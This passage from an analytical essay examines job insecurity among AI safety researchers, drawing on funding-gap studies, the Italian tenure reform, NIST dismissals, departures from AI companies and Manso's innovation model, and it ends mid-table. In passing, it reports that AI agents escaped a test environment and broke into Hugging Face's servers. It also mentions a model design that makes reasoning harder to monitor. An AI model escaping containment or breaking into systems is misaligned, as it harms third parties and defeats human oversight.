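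The delays were not perfectly random. Some happened because reviewers had turned down the first version of the application, and each extra attempt raised the chance of a gap by 12 percentage points. If weaker laboratories needed more attempts, their staff might already have been more likely to leave. But when Tham and colleagues adjusted for the number of attempts, the effect was 3.2 percentage points, slightly larger than before.

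Short gaps seem to have done more damage than long ones, which is harder to explain. Gaps of 30 to 90 days raised the chance of not working in the US by 4.5 percentage points, and longer gaps by only 1.1. The difference is small enough to be chance. It may also mean that people leave because they don't know whether the money will come, however long the gap turns out to be. One laboratory head described a technician who had to look for other work while funding was uncertain and had already started a new job by the time the money was secure. A union contract required another laboratory head to warn staff six months ahead if funding was not yet certain, which gave them reason to start applying elsewhere well before any money ran out.

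The total effect is modest. Tham and colleagues estimate that funding gaps account for about 5 percent of the people in their sample who were not working in the US five years later. The renewal model produces far larger losses, but it describes people who lose their contracts, whereas these laboratories only had to wait for their grants to be renewed. The sample excludes laboratories that failed to renew their grants, whose staff probably fared worse.

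### The protection of a second grant

In laboratories with several R01 grants, a funding gap had no detectable effect on anyone's employment. The laboratory head could pay salaries from another grant until the late one arrived. Laboratories with one grant had to cut spending sharply, and salaries were their largest cost. Universities sometimes offered bridge funding, but laboratory heads told Tham and colleagues that it was usually too small to keep people on.

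Professors seem to have had similar protection, because their jobs are typically permanent and universities pay at least part of their salaries. The estimate for faculty is imprecise, so an effect of up to about 3 points is still possible. Even so, a funding gap clearly harmed trainees more than others in the same laboratory.

A safety nonprofit with one funder is in much the same position as a single-grant laboratory. However, the additional grants in Tham and colleagues' sample also came from the NIH, so laboratories with more than one grant were protected without a second funder, probably because their grants ended on different dates. A safety nonprofit could get some of the same protection by asking its one funder for two overlapping grants instead of one large one.

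Suppose a ten-person nonprofit depends on one grant, and the renewal comes three months late. It needs three months' payroll in reserve to keep everyone. If the same money came as two equal grants ending a year apart, a three-month delay to one would stop only half the income, and a reserve of six weeks' payroll would be enough. The nonprofit would face twice as many renewals, so the expected shortfall over several years would be the same. But each shortfall would be half as large, and a small organisation is much more likely to cover it.

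The comparison between laboratories probably overstates how much a second grant helps on its own. Laboratories with several grants also had about twice as many people and more than twice as much NIH money, which would have given them other ways to cope.

Overlapping grants from the same funder also give no protection when that funder fails. The FTX Future Fund, which supported AI safety work among other causes, collapsed along with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022. Its staff resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. A group with two overlapping grants from the fund could have lost both, and only a second funder or a large reserve could have protected its researchers' jobs. The warning was about grants, so it doesn't show how many safety researchers lost their jobs.

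Some laboratory heads had adapted to the risk by timing their hiring so that postdocs and students would naturally leave around the time the grant might lapse. A nonprofit that did the same would have fewer layoffs, but only because it had made the jobs short-term from the start.

### Researchers who never applied

Insecure jobs can also deter people from entering a field. Until 2010, Italian universities hired assistant professors on permanent contracts, with tenure almost guaranteed after a three-year probationary period. A law passed in December 2010 replaced these posts with two kinds of fixed-term contract. One lasted up to three years and had no direct path to a permanent job. The other lasted three years and became a permanent associate professorship if the holder obtained a national qualification, which depended heavily on publications. About 90 percent of new assistant professors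 had fixed-term contracts in 2013, and by 2016 all new ones did.

*The Effects of Tenure-Track Systems on Selection and Productivity in Economics* (Nieddu, Nisticò and Pandolfi, 2025) compared people with doctorates in economics with people with doctorates in fields such as medicine and earth sciences. Before the reform, about half of the economists had gone into academic work, compared with fewer than 30 percent of people in the other fields. Five years after their doctorate, 32 percent of the pre-reform economists held a professorship of some rank in Italy. The reform lowered that share by almost 17 percentage points, or about half. Economists were still less likely to be in Italian academia nine years after their doctorate, so the reform had not merely delayed their entry.

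Few of them seem to have ended up without work. In surveys three to five years after the doctorate, the share of economists at foreign universities had doubled, rising by about 4 percentage points. The shares in the Italian public sector and in private companies had each risen by a little under 4 points.

The strongest graduates were probably the most likely to leave. Nieddu and colleagues used university funding during the doctorate as a rough sign of talent. The share in Italian academia fell by about 14 percentage points among economists who had this funding and 8 among the others, although that difference could be chance. The share who went to universities abroad rose by 5 points among the funded economists and 1.5 among the rest. Nieddu and colleagues found a similar pattern for leaving Italian academia when they instead measured talent by whether someone had published a paper by the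 end of the doctorate. The share in Italian academia also fell by 23 points among economists whose fathers were not working when they started university, compared with 11 among the others. People with less family money to fall back on may be less willing to risk taking a three-year contract.

Italy was also cutting university budgets in those years, and in 2011 it limited hiring to a fraction of the staff who retired. Some economists may therefore have left because there were fewer jobs, regardless of the type of contract. Nieddu and colleagues doubt that this was the main cause. They argue that a shortage of posts should have let universities choose stronger candidates, yet the stronger candidates were leaving. Economists who had moved abroad, or planned to, also gave no more weight to the lack of qualified jobs in Italy than earlier graduates had. This evidence is suggestive at best, because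 strong graduates also have the best offers abroad when jobs at home become scarce. The reform also made the new jobs worse in another way, by ending automatic pay rises for assistant professors.

Still, the people universities did hire on the new contracts went on to publish better work. Nieddu and colleagues compared economists hired between 2010 and 2012, when universities were using both the old and new contracts. Eleven years after the doctorate, the two groups had published similar numbers of papers, but those hired on fixed terms had over a third more articles in high-ranked journals. This is probably because they needed good publications to win a permanent job, which colleagues on the old contracts already had.

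Universities may also have offered the new contracts to a different kind of candidate. People in both groups had published about two papers when hired, so a large initial difference in ability is less likely, though still possible. Most of them had finished their doctorates before the reform, so the comparison mostly leaves out the later years, when more of the talented graduates stayed away. The comparison shows that insecure contracts can be associated with better papers from the people who take them, but not that Italian economics gained overall.

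### The effect of a narrow miss

A group's average performance can also rise just because its weaker members leave. *Early-career setback and future career impact*, by Yang Wang, Benjamin Jones and Dashun Wang, offers a way to distinguish this from real improvement in those who stay. It covers scientists who had first applied to the NIH within the previous three years and whose R01 applications between 1990 and 2005 scored just above or just below the funding threshold. The two groups had indistinguishable records beforehand, but the narrow winners received an average of $1.3 million over five years.

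Narrowly missing an NIH grant raised a scientist's chance of permanently disappearing from the NIH system over the next ten years by 12.6 percentage points. Most of the difference appeared in the year after the decision, when the near-miss group had 11.2 percent fewer active members than the winners. "Disappearing" means neither applying for nor receiving NIH grants, so it includes people who kept doing research at a company or in another country.

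The near-miss scientists who stayed went on to publish about as many papers each as the winners, but a larger share of their papers were highly cited. In the first five years, 16.1 percent of their papers were among the 5 percent most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3 percent of the winners' papers.

To check whether this was only because weaker scientists had left, Wang, Jones and Wang removed enough people from the winning group to make the exit rates equal. They removed winners with many papers but few hits, which raised the group's average hit rate as much as possible. The near-miss group still had the higher hit rate. Changes of topic, collaborators or institution did not explain the gap either, so greater effort or determination remains a possible cause.

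If a group loses one member in nine and the rest produce hits at a 21 percent higher rate, it produces about 7 percent more hits in total than a group that lost nobody. By this rough calculation, chance setbacks harmed the scientists who left but did not reduce the number of important papers.

But missing a grant is much less final than losing a job. By the second five years after applying, the near-miss group was receiving as much NIH money as the winners. The NIH normally pays these grants through an employer, so the scientists who recovered still had a post from which to apply again. A safety researcher whose contract ends after a failed experiment may not get a second attempt. Wang, Jones and Wang warn against deliberately putting obstacles in the way of young scientists, since only those who survive a setback can learn from it.

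### Probationary staff at NIST in 2025

The US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. New federal employees serve a probationary period, during which the government can dismiss them much more easily, and some have to serve another after a transfer or promotion. In early 2025, the institute was only about a year old and virtually all of its staff were on probation, according to Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*.

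On the first day of the new Trump administration in January 2025, the government's personnel office suggested that agencies consider dismissing probationary employees. A month later, NIST was preparing to dismiss as many as 500 people and had told some of them in person or by phone, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025). Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that the cuts would leave the AI Safety Institute "gutted", and Fortune (2025) described it as "effectively done for".

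The government actually dismissed far fewer people. On 3 March it dismissed 73 probationary employees at NIST. According to Axios (2025), 42 of them worked in the offices that ran a semiconductor subsidy programme, and none of the 73 were technical staff. The threat to the AI Safety Institute "did not come to fruition" (Hyperdimensional).

A researcher's risk in those weeks depended mostly on when they had been hired or last changed jobs. Someone who joined in 2024 could lose their job, while a colleague who did the same work but had passed probation had much stronger protection. The risk also depended on the agency. The National Science Foundation was already taking people back when NIST's staff lost their jobs, according to Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025). A federal court in California had just ruled that the personnel office had no authority to order such dismissals.

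The planned dismissals at the institute did not happen, but the episode shows how easily a new safety organisation could lose its staff when nearly all of them are on probation.

NIST lost more than 700 people during 2025, according to the American Institute of Physics, and the March dismissals made up only about a tenth of that total. About 80 of those who left had accepted a government offer of several months' pay to resign. CyberScoop reported that the agency's information technology laboratory lost about 89 people in a year and had 289 remaining. Its computer security division had 95 federal employees in February 2025, and more than 20 percent left after offers of voluntary resignation or early retirement, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

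Some of these people would have retired or left anyway, and the figures include no separate count for the AI Safety Institute. Still, the figures suggest that counting only dismissals would miss most of the damage from a year of job insecurity.

The institute's successor is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). At the end of September 2026, NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* described six teams, including ones for cyber-attacks and for chemical and biological risks, none of which was hiring. If a researcher leaves during such a period, the team may go without a replacement for some time, even if there are strong outside candidates.

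### Researchers with well-paid alternatives

Many safety researchers could find other work more easily than a biomedical postdoc, because they can program and train AI models, and companies pay well for those skills. A gap in funding would therefore probably reduce their earnings by less than the 20 percent that Tham and colleagues found, and leave fewer of them out of work.

The same alternatives make the problem worse for the employer. A laboratory technician may wait three months for a late grant because there are few other jobs nearby, but a machine-learning engineer can have an offer within weeks and may start looking at the first rumour of a delay. Axios similarly expected that technical staff dismissed from federal agencies might not want to return even if the government asked them to. After the Italian reform, the graduates with the strongest records also seem to have been the quickest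 to go elsewhere.

Job security matters more for employers that pay less. Academics in France, Germany and the UK earned roughly €800 to €1,200 a month more than those in Italy, and before 2010 a secure job partly made up for the difference. The reform removed that security without raising pay to compensate. A government institute or nonprofit that pays less than an AI company and offers only a two-year contract has a similar problem. A company that pays far more can offer less security and still fill its posts.

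Safety research loses a researcher who leaves a nonprofit to improve an AI company's products, but not one who joins the company's safety team. The NIH studies can't show how often each move would happen, because biomedical researchers had no comparable industry offering them several times their salary.

The protective effect of a second grant should carry over to AI safety better than the size of the losses, because in any field it depends on whether the employer can pay salaries. The results for trainees are probably also a fair guide for safety researchers with few alternatives, such as those who are early in their careers or specialize in policy or philosophy.

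Foreign researchers may be in the hardest position. In Tham and colleagues' sample, a funding gap was less likely to put them out of work than it was for their American-born colleagues, possibly because their visas gave them a strong reason to take any university job they could find. But nearly all of the foreign researchers who did stop working in the US left the country. A safety researcher on the usual American skilled-worker visa has up to 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor, change status or leave, so even a well-paid job offer helps only if it comes quickly.

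## Why safety researchers have left AI companies

In the best-known departures from AI companies, most of the researchers objected to how their employer, or the whole industry, was handling the risks of AI. Others lost their jobs over alleged misconduct, or left when the company reorganised their team. Late grants and expired contracts do not explain these departures. Neither the researcher nor the company publicly blamed a failed project or a bad year's results in any of the main cases, the kind of random setback that removes good people in the renewal model.

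The table lists the main cases since 2024. A dash means that the person's reason or the company's position is unclear.

| Date | Who left | Type | Reason the person gave | Company's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Leopold Aschenbrenner, OpenAI | Dismissal | He had shared a planning document with outside researchers for comment | He leaked information |
| April 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI | Disagreement | OpenAI was not ready for the systems it was building | – |
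| May 2024 | Jan Leike, OpenAI | Disagreement, then team closure | Products came before safety | The chief executive agreed there was more to do |
| October 2024 | Miles Brundage, OpenAI | Disagreement and team closure | Limits on publishing, among other reasons | – |
| February 2026 | A researcher, OpenAI | Disagreement | Advertising in ChatGPT could manipulate users | – |
| February 2026 (reported) | A senior safety executive, OpenAI | Dismissal | She denies the company's account; she had opposed a plan for AI erotica | She discriminated against a male colleague |
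| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | Disagreement, at least in part | The world was in peril, and values were hard to act on | – |
| July 2026 | Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI | Merger of teams | – | Safety and research now have one leader |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | Disagreement with the industry's direction | AI development was becoming dangerous | – |
| October 2026 | Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, OpenAI | Dismissal | They had put safety before the company's interests | They broke rules on sensitive information |
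| October 2026 | David Robinson, OpenAI | Disagreement | The company's culture left too little room for care | It keeps strengthening its safety practices |

It is unsurprising that expired contracts are not among the reported reasons for leaving, since regular company staff probably have contracts with no end date. Fellowships do have end dates, but a four-month fellowship that ends without a job offer seldom makes the news.

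Nobody in the table left simply for a better offer either, although such moves are common. At least seven OpenAI researchers went to Meta in 2025, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). In February 2026, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run its Preparedness team, which assessed whether new models could cause a catastrophe. People rarely announce that they left for money, so better offers probably explain more departures than public statements suggest.

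### Resignations over safety

In May 2024 OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and his colleague Jan Leike announced within hours of each other that they were leaving. They had led the superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems far more capable than people. Kokotajlo, William Saunders and Aschenbrenner had already left that year, according to Fortune (2024).

Leike said that safety had lost out to "shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get computing power. In Leike's account, the company's priorities caused the shortage. A team short of computing power produces fewer results, so its output alone can make it look weak or unlucky. Leike joined Anthropic the same month and continued the same kind of work there.

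Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that by August about half of OpenAI's roughly 30 staff working on long-term risk had left, leaving about 16. He couldn't speak for everyone who had resigned, but suspected they shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to building AGI (AI that matches people at most intellectual work) and was not ready for the consequences. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

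Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, left in October 2024. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, reported his exit as one of a series. Brundage gave limits on publishing as one reason, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. A guarantee against dismissal would not have addressed that complaint without more freedom to publish.

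Several resignations came close together in February 2026. A researcher left OpenAI after two years because of "deep reservations" about advertising in ChatGPT, according to the American radio station KFGO. Mrinank Sharma, who led a research team on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned with a public letter warning that the world was in peril. According to Tech Brew (2026), so many prominent exits at once point to a wider ethical problem, although turnover at large technology companies is normal.

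Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with severe warnings about where AI was heading. An incident at OpenAI contributed to his decision, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In July, OpenAI had revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. More job security at Anthropic could not have prevented that incident.

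David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI became public on 3 October. He had led transparency work on the safety team and written the safety reports for 12 product launches (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from launch to launch left too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*).

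Robinson objected to OpenAI's basic method of releasing a product, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards, which he said "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He resigned two days after the first reports that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni, but TechCrunch reported no connection when it covered his magazine essay. He had probably decided to leave before those reports, since such an essay usually takes more than two days to write and edit.

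Robinson described himself as one of OpenAI's longest-serving employees after three and a half years there. Either heavy turnover or fast growth could explain this. If a company doubled its staff every year and nobody left, only about 9 percent of employees would have been there for more than three and a half years.

### Closed and merged teams

OpenAI has also repeatedly reorganised its safety staff. In 2024 it dissolved the superalignment team and, later that year, the AGI readiness team, through which Brundage had advised the company.

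OpenAI's Preparedness team has changed leaders several times. Aleksander Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set it up in 2023. Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* that OpenAI moved him to another research role the following summer. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any real power. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had stepped down by April 2025. Scandinaro took over in February 2026 and ran the team for about five months.

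The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July 2026. OpenAI denies this, and told The Next Web that its research leaders for cyber-attacks, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times and OpenAI agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for the different risks. Nobody appears to have lost a job, and Scandinaro stayed to work on self-improving AI.

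A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had merged its safety and research organisations under one vice president, Mia Glaese. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety staff under a research leader. Johannes Heidecke, who had joined in 2021 and led safety systems since 2024, left the company.

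Such changes can be reasonable, because experts who work beside the engineers may notice problems sooner, and warnings from a separate risk team can go unread. But frequent changes of leader can harm researchers who keep their jobs. Someone who started an eighteen-month project under Scandinaro would have had a different boss before the project was half finished. The new boss may know nothing of the careful work behind a disappointing result, and may judge the researcher mainly on what happens next. The reorganisation then shortens the period on which the researcher is judged, even though the employment contract stays the same.

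Business Insider counted twelve executives who left OpenAI between January and August 2026, including a former finance chief who wanted to start something new and a chief revenue officer who had been there for eight months. The loss of several safety leaders therefore does not show that safety staff leave at a higher rate than other staff.

### The dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni

The most detailed public record of safety researchers losing their jobs against their will is about three people at OpenAI. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni studied whether people can monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes as it works. Jasmine Wang led a team at the UK AI Security Institute before returning to OpenAI in 2025. She co-led a programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

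Korbak and Balesni also worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had asked METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, to carry out an outside investigation. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. METR published a detailed report in late August, and on 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators more access.

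Less than three weeks later, the three researchers had lost their jobs. The Wall Street Journal broke the news on 1 October. According to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026), OpenAI said that they had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" and that its investigation had found a pattern of misconduct. Some of the information had allegedly gone to an outside group that evaluates AI models.

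By their own accounts, the three heard different reasons:

- Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him. He was told verbally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he said, as quoted by Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.
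- Balesni said that OpenAI's complaint was about speaking too much to outside safety organisations, with an implication of leaking company secrets. Balesni denied sharing any.
- Wang said that OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting work and asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department had not done so.

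On 8 October Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* argues that the three had followed the company's norms at the time. The Hugging Face investigation had no precedent, and OpenAI was still writing the rules for it while Korbak was dealing with METR. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and had consulted managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material. Wang had opened a sensitive email by accident, told the executive within minutes and again asked for her access to end.

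They also deny leaking information for a September article in The Information about a new technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that could make the model's reasoning harder to monitor. The article damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits to such designs. They had heard of another allegation, involving a memo to the board, but said OpenAI had never raised it with them.

OpenAI replied the next day that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026) and called them a response to a breach of trust (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). In an internal memo, a research leader strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations on outside evaluators, monitoring and open debate. OpenAI told NPR that each researcher had broken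 its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. METR declined to comment.

OpenAI reportedly dismissed three safety researchers after checking their personal phones and finding disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. The company suspected them of leaking model designs, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). The researchers maintain that they never gave confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI.

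On 29 October, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to Altman about the dismissals. They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and requested answers by 13 November.

The public evidence does not show who is right. Disappearing messages could hide a leak, but many people use them for ordinary privacy. If the messages are gone, neither side can use them to show whether the researchers leaked anything. OpenAI may have other evidence, but it has not published any. Wang's case supports OpenAI's statement that the matter went beyond outside evaluators. If her account is accurate, though, her mistake is a weak ground for dismissal, because she reported it herself.

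All three had spoken publicly about AI risk in September. Balesni put the chance that AI would kill all humans at more than ten percent, and Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and that he was glad he could say so. However, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) found no reporting that linked these comments to the dismissals. By the researchers' own count, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition on slowing down AI development, so expressing concern publicly cannot have been enough on its own to get someone fired.

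OpenAI says it dismissed the researchers for misconduct, while they describe something closer to retaliation, which means punishment by an employer for raising a concern or disclosing a danger. A two-year contract that protected them only from an unlucky result would not have helped, because most such contracts still allow dismissal for misconduct. They would have needed a right to see the allegations in writing and answer them before OpenAI decided.

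### Earlier dismissals and other companies

Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024 involved a similar dispute about outside contacts. *OpenAI #8*, by thezvi, discusses his account, in which he removed anything he considered sensitive from a document about preparing for AGI and then asked three outside researchers to comment on it. OpenAI treated this as a leak. Safety researchers often need outside experts to check their work, so they are more likely than many colleagues to come into conflict with confidentiality rules.

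The senior safety executive whose dismissal became public in February 2026 had opposed OpenAI's plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. OpenAI said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". As with the October dismissals, the two sides disagree about the reason, but neither has suggested that her work was poor.

Both leaders of Google's AI ethics team left in disputes with the company before the current generation of AI models. In December 2020, Timnit Gebru said Google had fired her after a disagreement over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said it had accepted her resignation. Two months later, it dismissed her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, for allegedly moving confidential documents out of the company. Both worked in Google's research division, which was then separate from DeepMind.

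Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to groups building generative AI products. As with OpenAI's Preparedness team, this mainly changed what people worked on and whom they reported to.

CNN reported in January 2026 that three people who had worked on xAI's small safety team had announced their departures within a few weeks around the end of 2025. They gave no public reasons. Two xAI co-founders, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, left in February. They posted friendly farewells, but Elon Musk gave the impression that he had pushed them out, according to Tech Brew. Wu and Ba were not safety researchers, but their case shows how hard it can be to tell a resignation from a dismissal.

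OpenAI accounts for most of the known cases, but this may partly reflect how closely journalists follow it and how many of its former employees speak publicly. OpenAI's larger share does not show that safety researchers at Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI have more secure jobs.

### Could half a team leave by chance?

Kokotajlo's estimate allows a rough check on whether ordinary turnover could explain the 2024 exits. Suppose that 15 percent of a safety team leaves in a normal year, and that each person's chance of leaving is independent of everyone else's. A team of 30 would lose 4.5 people in an average year. The chance of losing at least 14, which would leave 16 or fewer, is:

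P(X ≥ 14) = Σ C(30, k) × 0.15^k × 0.85^(30−k), summed from k = 14 to 30

C(30, k) is the number of ways to choose which k people leave. The sum is about 0.00004, so a year like this would happen about once in 26,000 years.

The result depends on two uncertain numbers, Kokotajlo's count and the assumed rate of turnover. If he overcounted and only ten people left, the chance of at least ten exits would be about 1 percent. If normal turnover were 25 percent, the chance of at least 14 exits would be 0.8 percent, and at 30 percent it would be 4 percent. Turnover could plausibly be that high at a fast-growing company whose staff constantly receive job offers.

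An unusual year may also be picked out because it made the news. But even if someone had watched 20 such teams for five years, the chance of seeing at least one year this bad would be only about 0.4 percent if people left independently at a rate of 15 percent a year. Independent departures at that rate are therefore a very unlikely explanation.

Like shared luck in the renewal model, shared causes could easily produce such a year without raising average turnover. Suppose that in nine years out of ten each person has an 11 percent chance of leaving, but in the tenth a crisis raises it to 50 percent. Average turnover is still about 15 percent, but the chance of losing at least 14 people in any given year is about 7 percent, nearly two thousand times what it would be if people left independently.

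OpenAI went through a leadership crisis in November 2023. Its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days, and three board members focused on AGI safety lost their seats. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that his concerns about the culture had begun before then. Departures can also encourage more departures, because people who lose trusted colleagues have less reason to stay.

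The calculation cannot show whether the shared cause was a disagreement, because generous offers from a rival or a setback that hit the whole team could have the same effect. The researchers' statements when they left are better evidence of disagreement than the number who left.

### What the public record misses

Public departures are not a representative sample of all departures. A well-known researcher who resigns over safety may write an essay that newspapers quote for weeks. When someone leaves after a failed experiment, neither they nor their employer has much reason to announce it.

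Suppose 20 safety researchers leave a company in a year, four over disagreements about safety and 16 for other reasons. If two of the four and one of the 16 publicly explain why they left, two-thirds of the public explanations will be about safety, although disagreements about safety caused only a fifth of the departures.

AI companies don't publish attrition rates for their safety teams, so outsiders cannot correct for this. It would help to know what share of the people who joined a safety team in a given year were still doing safety work there two years later, compared with the same share for other research teams. Companies would also need to record why people left to show how many did so after a random setback. The known cases show that some safety researchers have left over disagreements or been dismissed on disputed grounds, but they don't establish that few leave because of bad luck.

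### Resignations and protection from dismissal

Of the 13 people in the table, OpenAI dismissed five, seven resigned, and Heidecke left after a merger in circumstances that remain unclear. Protection from dismissal could have directly helped only the five, and only if the company could not prove its allegations through a fair procedure. Leike, for example, resigned, and a permanent job at OpenAI would not have given him the computing power he needed to do it well.

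Job protection may indirectly affect some departures. A researcher who can criticise a launch without risking their job might stay and argue rather than resign before speaking out. Some people also resign because a manager has made it clear that they will otherwise be dismissed. Protection would strengthen a researcher's position in those cases if it also covered people who had formally resigned.

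Researchers who resign over safety don't all want the same changes. Brundage wanted fewer limits on publishing, while Robinson wanted OpenAI to be much more careful before a launch. A company could make or refuse both changes regardless of how long its researchers' contracts are or how secure their jobs are.

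## How job security changes the research people attempt

Having little time before a contract renewal can also affect the work of researchers who keep their jobs. Someone whose contract is up for renewal in nine months has a reason to avoid a project that needs eighteen, even if it is more valuable. A safety team can miss out on research this way because nobody proposes the slow projects.

### The value of trying something new

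In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) modelled this as a choice over two periods, such as two years. Each year, a researcher uses either a known method, which has a known chance of success, or a new one, whose chance is uncertain. The new method is less likely to succeed at first. But if it succeeds, the researcher learns it is better than the known method and keeps using it. If it fails, the researcher goes back to the known method.

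Suppose the known method of finding flaws in a model's safeguards has a 60 percent chance of success each year. A new method has a 45 percent chance of being sound. If it is sound it always succeeds, and if not it never does. A researcher who tries the new method has a 45 percent chance of success in the first year. The chance rises to 78 percent in the second year, because the researcher can keep using the new method if it worked and return to the known one if it didn't (45 percent plus 60 percent of the remaining 55 percent).

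| | Known method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success in year one | 60% | 45% |
| Chance of success in year two | 60% | 78% |
| Expected successes over two years | 1.20 | 1.23 |
| Expected successes if a failure in year one ends the job | 0.96 | 0.90 |

The new method is slightly better than the known one over two years. If the employer dismisses anyone who fails in the first year, the known method becomes better, because a researcher whose new method fails cannot return to the known one in the second year. A researcher who mainly wants to keep the job has even more reason to choose the known method, since the risk of dismissal is 40 percent with it and 55 percent with the new one.

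In general, the new method is worth trying over two years if

a ≥ p / (1 + b − p)

p is the known method's chance of success, a is the new method's chance at the start, and b is the new method's chance after it has succeeded. In the example, p is 0.6 and b is 1, so a has to be at least 0.43.

Manso notes that people with more periods ahead of them should accept more early failure, because they can use what they learn for longer. If the example runs for n years and the old method's chance of success is p, the new method is worth trying when its initial chance of success is at least p / (n − (n − 1)p). With p at 60 percent, that minimum is 60 percent for a researcher with one year left, 43 percent with two, 33 percent with three and 20 percent with six.

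### Paying for late success

In Manso's model, the employer sees the results but not which method the researcher used. The researcher can also slack off, which saves effort but makes success less likely than with either method.

A bonus for success in the first year encourages researchers to use the known method, which has a 60 percent chance of earning it, compared with 45 percent for the new one. A bonus for success in the second year encourages them to try the new method, which then has a 78 percent chance, compared with 60 percent for the known one. The cheapest contract that gets a researcher to try the new method therefore pays nothing for success in the first year and offers rewards only in the second. Under this contract, someone who fails and then succeeds earns more than someone who succeeds and then fails.

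Sometimes the best contract pays the researcher for an early failure. This happens when the researcher is tempted to use the known method and an early failure is stronger evidence than two successes that they tried the new one. In the example, a failure in the first year is 1.38 times as likely with the new method as with the known one, while two successes are 1.25 times as likely. Paying only for failure would encourage slacking, so the contract also has to pay well for later success.

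A series of short contracts works as well as a long one if the employer wants people to use known methods, but it works less well if the employer wants them to try new ones, and sometimes it can't work at all. An employer that can make promises for only one year at a time has to reward either success in that year, which encourages the known method, or failure, which encourages slacking.

The threat of dismissal discourages both slacking and experimenting. Dismissing people after an early failure can help if slacking is the bigger problem, but if the problem is more often caution, the employer does better by promising to keep people even when it would later prefer to let them go. Manso's examples of such a promise are tenure and the guaranteed years that universities usually give researchers before tenure.

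A safety team's manager usually knows more than the employer in this model. Someone who leads six researchers can see who tried a new method and reward the attempt, whatever the result. Manso finds that even imperfect evidence of what the researcher did should affect pay. A good manager can therefore partly make up for the lack of a long contract, at least until a reorganisation brings in a different manager.

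Researchers also have to believe that the employer will tolerate failure. Manso describes a team at Bank of America that tested new services in 25 branches and had a target failure rate of 30 percent. Only 10 percent of its tests failed in the first year. The team's leader explained that the bank would not accept the team if it failed too often.

### An experiment with lemonade stands

Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested these ideas in a Harvard laboratory with 379 people. Each participant ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing its location, price and recipe. A letter from the previous manager described a strategy that worked well in the business district and mentioned that the manager had never tried another location. The school was the most profitable location, but anyone who moved there had to change the recipe or price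 considerably to earn as much as before.

The participants faced the same choices but had different pay schemes.

| Pay scheme | Share who found the best location |
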